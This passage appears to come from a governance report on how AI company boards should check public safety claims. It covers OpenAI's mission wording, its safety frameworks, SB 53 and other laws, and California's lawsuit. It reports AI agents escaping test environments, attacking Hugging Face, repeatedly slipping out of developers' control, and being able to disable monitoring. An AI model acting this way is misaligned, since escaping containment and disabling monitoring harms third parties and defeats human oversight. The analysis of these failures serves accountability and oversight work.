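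OpenAI removed the mention of safety from the mission statement in its tax return, though the mission sentence in its Charter never had one. Gioino quotes the company's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The new statement is more accurate in one respect, because the returns for 2021 to 2023 wrongly described the mission as building AGI. *Not For Private Gain* criticizes OpenAI for sometimes describing its mission this way, when the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it.

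The change still matters because the tax authority's instructions tell a charity to give the mission that its governing body has adopted. Either OpenAI's board adopted several versions, or staff wrote the line without checking it against the Charter. The 2024 return also left out the statement that OpenAI was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been in every earlier return. Anyone worried about the restructuring had more reason to notice that omission, because it concerned what the restructuring changed.

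Alnoor Ebrahim, the scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University who first noticed the missing word, argued that OpenAI was putting profit above safety and that its boards would be hard to hold accountable for safety because neither mission mentions it. He overlooks the mission-only clause in the Group's certificate, which binds directors far more tightly than a word in a tax return. But his concern is still partly justified, because the mission that the clause refers to doesn't include the word "safe". A director who sincerely believed that humanity would benefit if OpenAI reached AGI first could accept a good deal of danger and still comply with the clause.

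OpenAI's newer texts do not change the mission. The company can rewrite the five principles it published in 2026 at any time. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) repeated the Charter's wording that June and added that powerful systems must remain safe and under human control. OpenAI still emphasizes safety when it writes about its mission, but mostly in documents that are easy to change.

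The finished entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Promise | To "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
| Sources | The Group's certificate, restructuring agreements, OpenAI Charter, 2024 tax return |
| Legal force | Binding |
| How to change it | Written approval from the Foundation, which must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before consenting |
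| Owner | The chair of the Foundation's board, with the general counsel as deputy |
| Evidence | The annual public report on progress that the restructuring agreements require |
| Wording to avoid | "Our mission is to build AGI" |
| Open point | Tax returns before 2024 gave a different mission. Find out whether the board approved it |

With this entry, the staff preparing the 2024 return would have known that the line was about to change, and OpenAI could have explained why before a newspaper asked.

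### A second entry: OpenAI's two safety frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its Frontier Governance Framework address many of the same topics but contain different promises. The newer one is weaker in some places and stricter in others, though critics have focused on where it is weaker.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
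| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Models with the most dangerous cyber abilities | Called "Critical". OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Called "Tier 3", in nearly the same words, but with no halt to development |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
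| Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders | Decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and judges the safeguards, though company leaders can overrule it | Makes recommendations |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Not covered | Covered, though the approach is "exploratory" |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered if they greatly extend what AI can do | Covered only in some cases |

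Not For Private Gain says the newer document casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to whatever it leaves out. The critics overstate the difference on outside testing, because the older promise already had so many conditions that OpenAI could usually avoid it. Their argument is stronger on the promise to halt development, which is the most demanding promise in either document and has no counterpart in the one that regulators can enforce.

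OpenAI says the newer document covers "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework also applies where its practices go further. When it announced the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic also has a compliance framework for regulators alongside a voluntary policy, which it has revised several times. A company that wants to limit its legal exposure may still intend to do more than the law requires. But the public then has only the company's word for any promise that goes beyond the legal minimum, so a board should know exactly which promises do.

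Within three months, OpenAI had to consider whether its promise about Critical models applied to an upcoming model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on August 7 that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and it now required stronger isolation and monitoring for Astra. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs stopped until they met the new standard, while those that already met it continued. The company also said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) described this more bluntly in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* and reported that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

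OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first to do so. OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, but the company had still not updated the framework. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it already needed them, although the framework was meant to have them ready.

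Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on which sentence of the promise is considered. OpenAI can argue that it kept the promise to halt development, because it described new safeguards on August 18 and did not formally classify Astra as Critical until September. The framework does not specify where OpenAI must set out the safeguards, so a blog post may be enough. The counterargument is that some work on Astra continued after August 7, when OpenAI already suspected that the model was Critical. It is hard to argue that OpenAI made the expected update, since it released a Critical model under a framework with no standard for one.

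OpenAI has since moved slowly. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, it said it was working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The posts on its *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9 don't include a revised Preparedness Framework. On November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, another blog post, which covers its safeguards from research to release. OpenAI's latest safety promises are therefore in blog posts, the type of document with the least force.

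A register would need an entry for the halt, marked "disputed", and another for the update, marked "missed". Before the release on September 3, someone should have shown both entries to the Safety and Security Committee, which could have asked OpenAI either to update the framework or to say publicly that it had not. Nothing public indicates whether this happened.

### Who should approve a new statement

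The full board should approve statements that change or interpret the company's mission, its structure or who controls it, because only the board can ensure that the company carries them out. The board has too little time and acts too slowly to approve statements that the company makes more often.

A board committee can examine the evidence more closely, especially if its members understand AI. Under OpenAI's rules, the committee oversees decisions but does not approve them. Staff will present material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", while the legal department runs the process. Under the older framework, too, company leaders make the decisions and the committee oversees them. Neither document gives the committee a say over the announcement of a new model.

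Listed companies commonly have a disclosure committee, a group of managers who check financial statements and other investor documents before publication. The SEC has recommended these committees since 2002. The members usually include the general counsel and the chief accountant, and an AI company could add the head of safety testing. These managers know the facts and can answer within a day, but they all ultimately work for the chief executive, whose announcement they may have to stop.

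Having the general counsel alone approve statements is even faster. Lawyers are good at spotting a claim that could lead to a lawsuit, but they can seldom tell whether a test result supports it. They may also prefer vague language, which is easy to defend and tells the public very little.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest in *How to design an AI ethics board* that AI companies could set up a separate board to review model releases and research publications, interpret the company's ethical principles, and receive reports from whistleblowers. The board could block or delay a publication if its decisions were binding on the company. It would be suited to identifying accurate statements that could help someone misuse a model, a danger that lawyers and accountants are likely to miss. It could also decide what vague promises mean before a dispute arises, such as what OpenAI counts as a "safety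 and security" issue.

The record of such boards is mixed. Schuett and colleagues recount that Google closed its AI ethics council a week after announcing it because of protests over some of the members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the board's eleven members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. An approval body is of little use if management can announce a product before consulting it. DeepMind's internal review committee had more influence and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes.

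Review before publication makes most sense for announcements about the company's structure and factual safety claims, which are hard to take back. It would do harm by delaying urgent warnings. If criminals are exploiting a flaw in a model, the safety team should be able to tell users at once and inform the committee the same day. Directors take on some risk when they approve a statement in advance, because they can no longer say they did not know about it. This may make them more careful or more reluctant to review statements.

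### Tesla and the chief executive's posts

Interviews and personal social media accounts are harder to supervise, and the best-documented attempt, at Tesla, went badly. On August 7, 2018, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share, with "funding secured". The SEC sued, alleging that Musk had not agreed the main terms with any investor. Under the settlement that September, Musk and Tesla paid $20 million each, and Musk stepped down as chair for at least three years. Tesla agreed to appoint two new independent directors, form a committee of independent directors and review Musk's communications about the company in advance.

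Tesla's policy required approval for any written statement that contained, or reasonably could contain, information important to investors, but in practice Musk decided which posts those were. In February 2019 he wrote that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year. A company lawyer saw the post only after it had gone out. About four hours later Musk corrected it, saying that Tesla might reach an annual rate of 500,000 by the end of the year and would deliver about 400,000 cars. The SEC asked the court to hold Musk in contempt and told the judge that he had not submitted a single post for approval since the policy began.

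The judge told the two sides to negotiate. Their amendment of April 2019 replaced the general test with a list of subjects, including Tesla's finances, possible mergers, new production or delivery figures, and Musk's own dealings in its shares. A securities lawyer at Tesla had to approve any written statement on these subjects beforehand.

This made violations easier to identify but did not end the arguments. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that SEC officials had written to Tesla about two later posts, one on how many solar roofs it would make and another in which Musk called its share price too high. Musk had not submitted either for approval, and Tesla maintained that neither needed it. The SEC accused the company of neglecting its duties under the settlement but did not return to court to seek a contempt ruling. Musk later tried to have the arrangement cancelled, but he lost in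 2022 and on appeal in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

Tesla's experience suggests that a list of subjects that require review works better than a general standard, and that the person who wants to post should not decide whether a post needs review. It also shows that a reviewer can do little if they work for the person they review and the board does not support them. The settlement covers Musk's statements about Tesla, so it does not apply to what he writes about xAI's models.

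Very little is public about similar rules at AI companies. OpenAI has published who handles changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic says it shares its regular reports on the risks of its models with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is not publicly known who approves the announcement of a new model at either company, or whether Sam Altman or Dario Amodei must clear posts with a lawyer or prepare with one for interviews. Not For Private Gain could not confirm that OpenAI Group has set up the three board committees that the restructuring agreements require.

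These rules matter because an interview can cover subjects addressed in a company's most important documents. Not For Private Gain mentions an interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of the year that he would call AGI. OpenAI's mission and the Charter's promise to stop competing both depend on what counts as AGI. Listeners could reasonably wonder whether Altman was giving a personal guess or the company's assessment.

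A workable rule would let the chief executive speculate freely as long as they say when they are doing so. On listed subjects, such as test results, incidents and plans for the company's structure, they could only repeat facts the company has already approved. Nobody can approve a live interview in advance, so staff would check the transcript within a day. The rule should still let directors disagree in public. Christiano's personal statement was probably more useful to readers than the official announcement, and a review process that removed it would have made OpenAI's statements more consistent but less candid.

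### An invented example: 600 items a quarter

Suppose an AI company publishes 600 items a quarter, including blog posts, sales pages, interviews and technical documents. Twelve concern its mission, structure or control, 90 make a factual claim about safety, and 498 do neither. A committee of four part-time directors oversees these items, and each director can spend 20 hours a quarter on this.

| Type of item | Number | Time for a proper review | Hours per director |
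|---|---|---|---|
| Mission, structure or control | 12 | 1 hour | 12 |
| Factual safety claim | 90 | 1 hour | 90 |
| Neither | 498 | 3 minutes | 25 |
| Total | 600 | | 127 |

Reviewing everything would take each director more than six times as long as they have. If they approved all 600 items in the time available, they would spend two minutes on each. Leaving out the 498 would give them about 12 minutes per item, which is enough to read a blog post but not the test report behind it. The review would then be a formality, with approvals recorded in the meeting minutes by directors who know little more than the communications staff have told them. It can also do harm, because employees may check their own work less carefully if they think the committee will catch mistakes. Schuett and colleagues raise the same concern about ethics boards, and doubt that part-time members could do a time-consuming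 review properly.

The directors could use their 20 hours better by spending 12 hours on the structural items, six hours on the six safety claims that staff consider most important or doubtful, and two hours on four other safety claims chosen at random. Managers would approve the remaining safety claims, and the other 498 items would get only a quick sort in advance.

This plan depends on having enough staff. If tracing a safety claim to its evidence takes six hours, 90 claims take 540 hours. Preparing the 12 structural items at ten hours each adds 120 hours, sorting the other 498 items at ten minutes each adds 83, and updating a register of 150 promises at half an hour each adds 75. The total is 818 hours a quarter, or slightly less than two full-time jobs.

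The work would come in bursts, however. A big model launch might produce 30 safety statements in one week, which would take 180 hours to check. But most would repeat the same few facts. If the 30 statements rest on eight underlying claims, staff could check those in 48 hours and let everyone reuse the approved wording. Three people could then manage a launch without delaying it. At least one should be able to interpret a safety evaluation, and another should be a lawyer.

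Sorting will also produce mistakes, since people can miss a safety claim on a sales page. Checking a random sample of 50 items takes little effort and helps show whether the sorting works. If ten of the 498 items contain a missed claim, the sample has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may have no staff of its own. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone specifically to oversee the Group, although the restructuring agreements require the Group to provide people and resources free of charge. Employees borrowed from the Group would bring useful knowledge, but they would eventually return to the managers whose claims they had questioned. The committee should therefore choose its own staff and set their pay, even if the Group covers the cost.

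## Checking safety claims before publication

A checker has to decide what kind of claim a safety claim is before tracing it to its evidence, because facts, promises and forecasts need different evidence, and puffery (praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on) can have none. OpenAI mixed several kinds in its reply to a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed in November 2026. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes a spokesperson who said that OpenAI had "commissioned and published a separate independent report" (a fact) and would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office (a promise). The spokesperson also said that the company takes misalignment (AI behaviour its developers did not intend) "seriously", which is puffery.

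A checker can test the fact by finding the report and asking who paid its writers. They need to know who will keep the promise, and they should add it to the promise register. A forecast needs a reasonable basis on the day the company makes it. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the most dangerous level. Missing that target did not make the original statement deceptive, but repeating it after managers knew they would miss the target might have been deceptive. Puffery seldom leads to liability, but a few extra words can turn it into a factual claim, as in "We take safety so seriously that our staff watch every test," which is false if staff missed one.

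### One sentence, from draft to decision

Suppose an AI company ran 40 tests of its models' hacking abilities last quarter, and its staff draft the sentence "We test our most capable models in isolated environments under constant monitoring." A checker has to split that sentence into at least four claims and find a record for each.

| Part of the sentence | Record to look for | What the checker finds |
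|---|---|---|
| "our most capable models" | A list of all models tested, including unreleased ones | The testing rules do not cover two experimental models |
| "isolated environments" | Network settings for each test | 36 of the 40 tests had no internet access |
| "constant" | Monitoring logs with start and stop times | Monitoring ran from start to finish in 31 tests |
| "monitoring" | The staff rota and response times | Software raises alerts, but staff read them only on weekdays |

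The checker should get the numbers behind a safety claim from system logs, not from the manager who wants to publish it, and must collect them before publication. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main federal law against misleading consumers, forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the Commission's 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If the claim mentions a particular kind of proof, such as independent tests, the company must have that proof.

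Next, the checker asks what a reader would take the sentence to mean. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The overall impression counts, so a sentence can be literally true and still deceive. A security engineer may know that "isolated" rarely means escape-proof, but a hospital manager choosing an AI supplier would probably conclude that a dangerous model cannot get out and that somebody would notice at once if it did.

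OpenAI's account of the July attack on Hugging Face shows how easily a public statement can mislead. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said OpenAI's agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers. But someone who read only OpenAI's statement could think that neither company's customers were affected.

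The checker then looks for facts that would change the reader's impression, even if they don't contradict any word in the sentence. Suppose the invented company's models got out of a test environment twice last spring, before the quarter that the logs cover. A reader who knew this would understand "isolated" quite differently. The checker can start with the incident log, but the people who run the tests may know more. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who manage the most serious risks a way to report dangers and violations anonymously. The company must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with anyone a report accuses. Directors should compare these reports with the company's recent public claims.

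Finally, the company publishes the sentence, narrows it or drops it. The original is unsafe to publish. A narrower version might read: "Last quarter, 36 of our 40 tests of hacking ability ran without internet access, and automated monitoring covered 31 of them throughout. In the spring, models left a test environment twice." Many companies would rather publish nothing, and in most cases deception law lets them stay silent. They may also have a good reason to wait, such as when the details would tell attackers which tests are unmonitored. Whatever the company decides, the checker should keep a dated file containing the sentence, the evidence and the name of the person who decided, because a court may later ask whether the company's belief was reasonable.

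### The laws on false safety claims

Several laws can apply to the same sentence, and they differ mainly in who can sue and for how much.

| Law | Who enforces it | What a false claim can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | The Commission | Usually a binding order first, then penalties for breaking it |
| California's unfair competition law | The attorney general, local prosecutors and people who lost money or property | Court orders and repayment, plus up to $2,500 per violation in a public case |
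| SB 53 | California's attorney general only | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | For misleading information given to the Commission, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. When the state sues, it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that any particular person believed the claim, only that the public was likely to be misled. The $2,500 penalty applies to each violation, so the total can be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted the company's misleading communications one by one.

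SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is narrower and contains two bans. The first forbids any frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. The second forbids large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, to make false statements about their "implementation of, or compliance with, [their] frontier AI framework" (the law's term for a safety framework). The law excepts statements that were both made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest belief that nobody checked may not be enough. This is stricter than the Delaware rule in Malone v. Brincat, which makes directors liable only for falsehoods they know about, although under SB 53 the company pays, not the director.

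SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers therefore falls outside the law, even if the chatbot harms many teenagers in separate incidents. Only large developers face penalties, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

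Companies also cannot easily avoid the law by choosing which document to call their framework, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore seems to count alongside the Frontier Governance Framework. Even if a court disagreed, a false statement about the Preparedness Framework could still break the first ban, which covers any claim about managing catastrophic risk.

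OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, prompted an early dispute over the law. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had complained about the release. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's Preparedness Framework therefore required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research. It said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". In its safety report on the model, OpenAI said it needed the safeguards only when a model had both high cyber capability and the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second.

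The ambiguity may give OpenAI only limited protection. SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements, but the law separately penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and that provision has no such exception. OpenAI could therefore owe a penalty if a court preferred the watchdog's reading, even if the company had sincerely believed it was complying. The easiest way for a company to avoid this risk is to settle what a promise means before publishing it, which takes a lawyer and an engineer a few hours.

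These quotations are from SB 53 as enacted in 2025. In September 2026 California added two laws on AI auditing. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that state law requires. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards had settled. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that Connecticut and Virginia have similar auditing laws. Until the register opens, a checker who sees "independently audited" in a draft should ask who did the audit and what they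 examined.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to make a board committee or another suitable independent body responsible for overseeing the most serious risks, and to give it adequate resources. SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to describe their internal governance but lets them decide the board's role. Signatories to the EU code also report on their models to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where the public needs them to assess or reduce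 those risks.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The July attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on November 16, partly over the difference between what OpenAI had told the public about its tests and what happened in them.

| OpenAI's assurance, as the state describes it | Facts that the state alleges or OpenAI has acknowledged |
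|---|---|
| It tests models in research environments secure enough to contain them | In July 2026 its agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. By November OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It keeps tests under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face |
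| It monitors its models robustly | One of its main monitoring tools did not run on the tests involved. In October it reported that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring |
| It has appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately removes safeguards from models during training and experiments |

The left-hand column contains the state's paraphrases, but the case will depend heavily on OpenAI's exact words. "We monitor our models" allows exceptions that "we monitor every test" would rule out. The last row is weaker than it looks. Testers have a good reason to switch off a model's refusals, since otherwise they cannot measure how much damage it could do. But a model without those refusals needs stronger isolation and closer monitoring, so removing them makes the first three assurances more important.

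Judging by the dates, a checker could have found the problem before the attack. Not For Private Gain reports that an OpenAI team noticed unusual activity by agents in May but did not understand its significance. Staff linked it to a cyber evaluation on June 27. OpenAI fixed a related server failure on July 4 and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. If someone had compared the list of running evaluations with the monitoring logs in late June, they should have seen that the monitoring tool was not covering these tests. OpenAI could then have turned the tool on for them or stopped assuring the public about it.

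OpenAI announced what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" on July 21, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face had already made the attack public. Fifteen states demanded a fuller account, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI published a detailed report on August 26, and California served a subpoena on September 30.

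In the complaint, the California Attorney General says OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to Xinhua, the state claims OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents.

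That leaves at least 53 incidents that the public had not heard about, but OpenAI may have had no duty to publish any of them. SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or injury, or if harm results from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's incidents might meet that definition, but even then the reports would be exempt from public records requests.

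OpenAI's disclosures could still have been misleading if it presented the 27 incidents as the full number. The state has a weaker argument if OpenAI offered them as examples. The seriousness of the other incidents also matters, because "lost control" could describe anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. The directors should have the number disclosed, the total, and a written definition of an incident before the company publishes either number.

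OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. It pointed to its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying and disclosing misalignment. It also said it had worked constructively with the attorney general's office, a claim that contradicts the state's account of the subpoenas. Not For Private Gain, one of OpenAI's firmer critics, agrees that such incidents are not unique to the company, but calls OpenAI's arguably the most serious. It notes that Anthropic's and Meta's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

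The reply is a better defense of what OpenAI has done since July than of what it said before. Other companies' failures cannot make OpenAI's assurances true, though they may affect what a well-informed reader would have understood by "secure". The new safeguards are mainly relevant to what a court should order now. OpenAI has also said that the Safety and Security Committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. This is a proper task for the committee, but the investigation should cover the company's earlier public statements as well as the technical failures.

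### Why the state used unfair competition and nuisance law

The caption of the complaint cites the unfair competition law and section 3494 of California's Civil Code, which lets public officers act to end a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. The state can use the unfair competition claim against both OpenAI's statements and its practices, while the nuisance claim concerns the danger that its testing creates for anyone with a computer connected to the internet. If the state had sued only over deception, OpenAI could have answered much of the case by deleting its assurances without making the tests safer.

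The caption does not cite SB 53, and neither Xinhua nor Smalley reports a separate claim under it. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a practice that breaks another statute is "unlawful" under the unfair competition law. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published safety framework, the state could use the unfair competition law to argue that OpenAI broke SB 53, without suing under SB 53 directly.

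The state has practical reasons to prefer the older laws. It mainly wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, and SB 53 provides for penalties but does not mention such orders. SB 53 also has the good-faith exception, and the state would have to tie each statement to catastrophic risk or to the framework. Under the unfair competition law, the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, repayment of money that OpenAI obtained improperly and any profits from the alleged violations. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, so the orders and the profits probably matter far more to OpenAI. Several nonprofits have also sued OpenAI and other developers under the same law, as Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out.

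### Suits over ChatGPT and the federal inquiry

Florida sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT in June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. The state alleges that the company marketed the chatbot to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts, of which four are for deceptive and unfair trade practices, one is for fraudulent misrepresentation, and the rest are for negligence, product liability and public nuisance. More careful wording would help OpenAI with the first five counts but much less with the others, which concern how it built and sold the product.

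The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct" as founder and chief executive. If that claim succeeds, chief executives will have a personal reason to let someone check their public statements about safety. OpenAI expressed sympathy for families who had lost children and defended its safety measures in a response quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

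Eight more states sued in October. Boone reports that they allege ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it. A checker would want to know how often the protections work, because a parent who reads that they exist will probably assume they work most of the time.

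The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, CBS News reported that the Commission had demanded documents from both companies over possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that it later sought testimony from Anthropic's executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The Commission has not accused either company of deception, but both may have to produce the evidence behind their safety claims. A company that kept a dated file for each claim could do so quickly. Claims made to investors come under separate securities rules.

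### Whether liability makes companies say less

Critics of laws like SB 53 argue that if a company can be punished for a misleading statement about risk, its lawyers will tell it to make fewer statements. Staff might stop discussing dangers in interviews and blog posts, especially if they disagree with most experts. The public would then learn less about AI risks from the people best informed about them.

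California's complaint gives this objection some support. The state uses OpenAI's publications as evidence, including an October report that agents could disable monitoring and a research report a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise. It also argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, partly because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. After reading the complaint, a cautious lawyer could advise a client not to publish such research or warnings. The same legal risk may discourage companies from making promises, which could explain why OpenAI left its promise to halt development out of the framework it wrote for regulators.

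So far, though, the threat of a lawsuit has not stopped OpenAI from publishing. It released both the October report and the later research after California announced its investigation. The good-faith exception in SB 53 should also protect a researcher who gives a sincere and reasonable warning that turns out to be wrong. If a company stops publishing reassurances it cannot support, the public loses little.

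Mandatory disclosure reduces the remaining problem because a company cannot lawfully keep quiet. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally, every three months by default. The maximum penalty for leaving out a required document is the same as for a false one. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the aim as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and government bodies checking their claims.

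The public will see only part of that evidence. Companies can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports are confidential, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymous, combined information about them each year. Ziosi argues that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state appears to have learned the number of OpenAI's losses of control, 80, through an investigation rather than routine reports, which supports that argument.

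Disclosure rules and liability therefore work better together than either does alone, because a company that faces only liability can protect itself by saying nothing, and one that faces only a duty to disclose can fill its reports with unchecked claims. The rules still leave out much of what a candid company might choose to publish, such as research on why its own monitoring fails. A board can protect this candour by asking for the full check on reassurances and a quicker one on warnings. Reassurances need more checking because wrongly saying a model is contained may leave other people unprotected, while a mistaken warning may lose the company some sales.

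## Announcing a change of mission, structure or safety commitments

When a company changes its mission, its structure or a safety commitment, it has to change a governance document and a public statement together. If it publishes the statement first, it describes an arrangement that does not exist yet and that others may still be able to block. The board can avoid this by deciding the order of events before anyone drafts the announcement.

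### The steps in order

Suppose OpenAI Group wanted to reword its mission.

1. The general counsel lists every consent and notice that the governance documents require. The Group's board and stockholders would have to amend the certificate, and the Foundation would have to approve the new wording in writing, after giving the attorneys general at least 21 days' notice.
2. The company obtains the consents in the order the documents set. If the Foundation approved before the 21 days were over, it would break the restructuring agreements even if nobody objected to the new mission.
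3. Executives brief regulators on the rest of the plan, then tell staff shortly before the public hears. Staff will have to answer questions about the change, and a plan that thousands of employees know about seldom stays private for long.
4. The company publishes the old and new texts together, with the differences marked. It gives its reasons, the date the change takes effect and the names of the bodies that approved it.
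5. The board's secretary files the announcement with the minutes of the vote. The minutes should contain the exact text the directors approved, the evidence they saw, the alternatives they rejected, and any conflicts of interest or votes against. The boards of the Foundation and the Group would each hold their own vote and keep their own minutes, because directors who sit on both owe a different duty on each.

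The list is shorter for documents with less legal force. Google, for example, needed nobody's consent to rewrite its AI principles.

A company can publish a proposal early and ask for comments, provided it calls it a proposal and names everyone who still has to agree. If it announces the plan as settled, regulators may learn of it from the news and start an inquiry before they have the company's evidence, while staff and investors start to rely on terms that may change. Directors also find it harder to reject or change the plan, because the company would then have to explain the reversal publicly.

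### OpenAI's restructuring

In September 2024 Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would become a more traditional for-profit the next year, and the news soon became public. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review on October 9 "in reaction to news" of the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. OpenAI first confirmed the plan publicly on December 27 (Fortune, 2024), eleven weeks after Delaware began its review.

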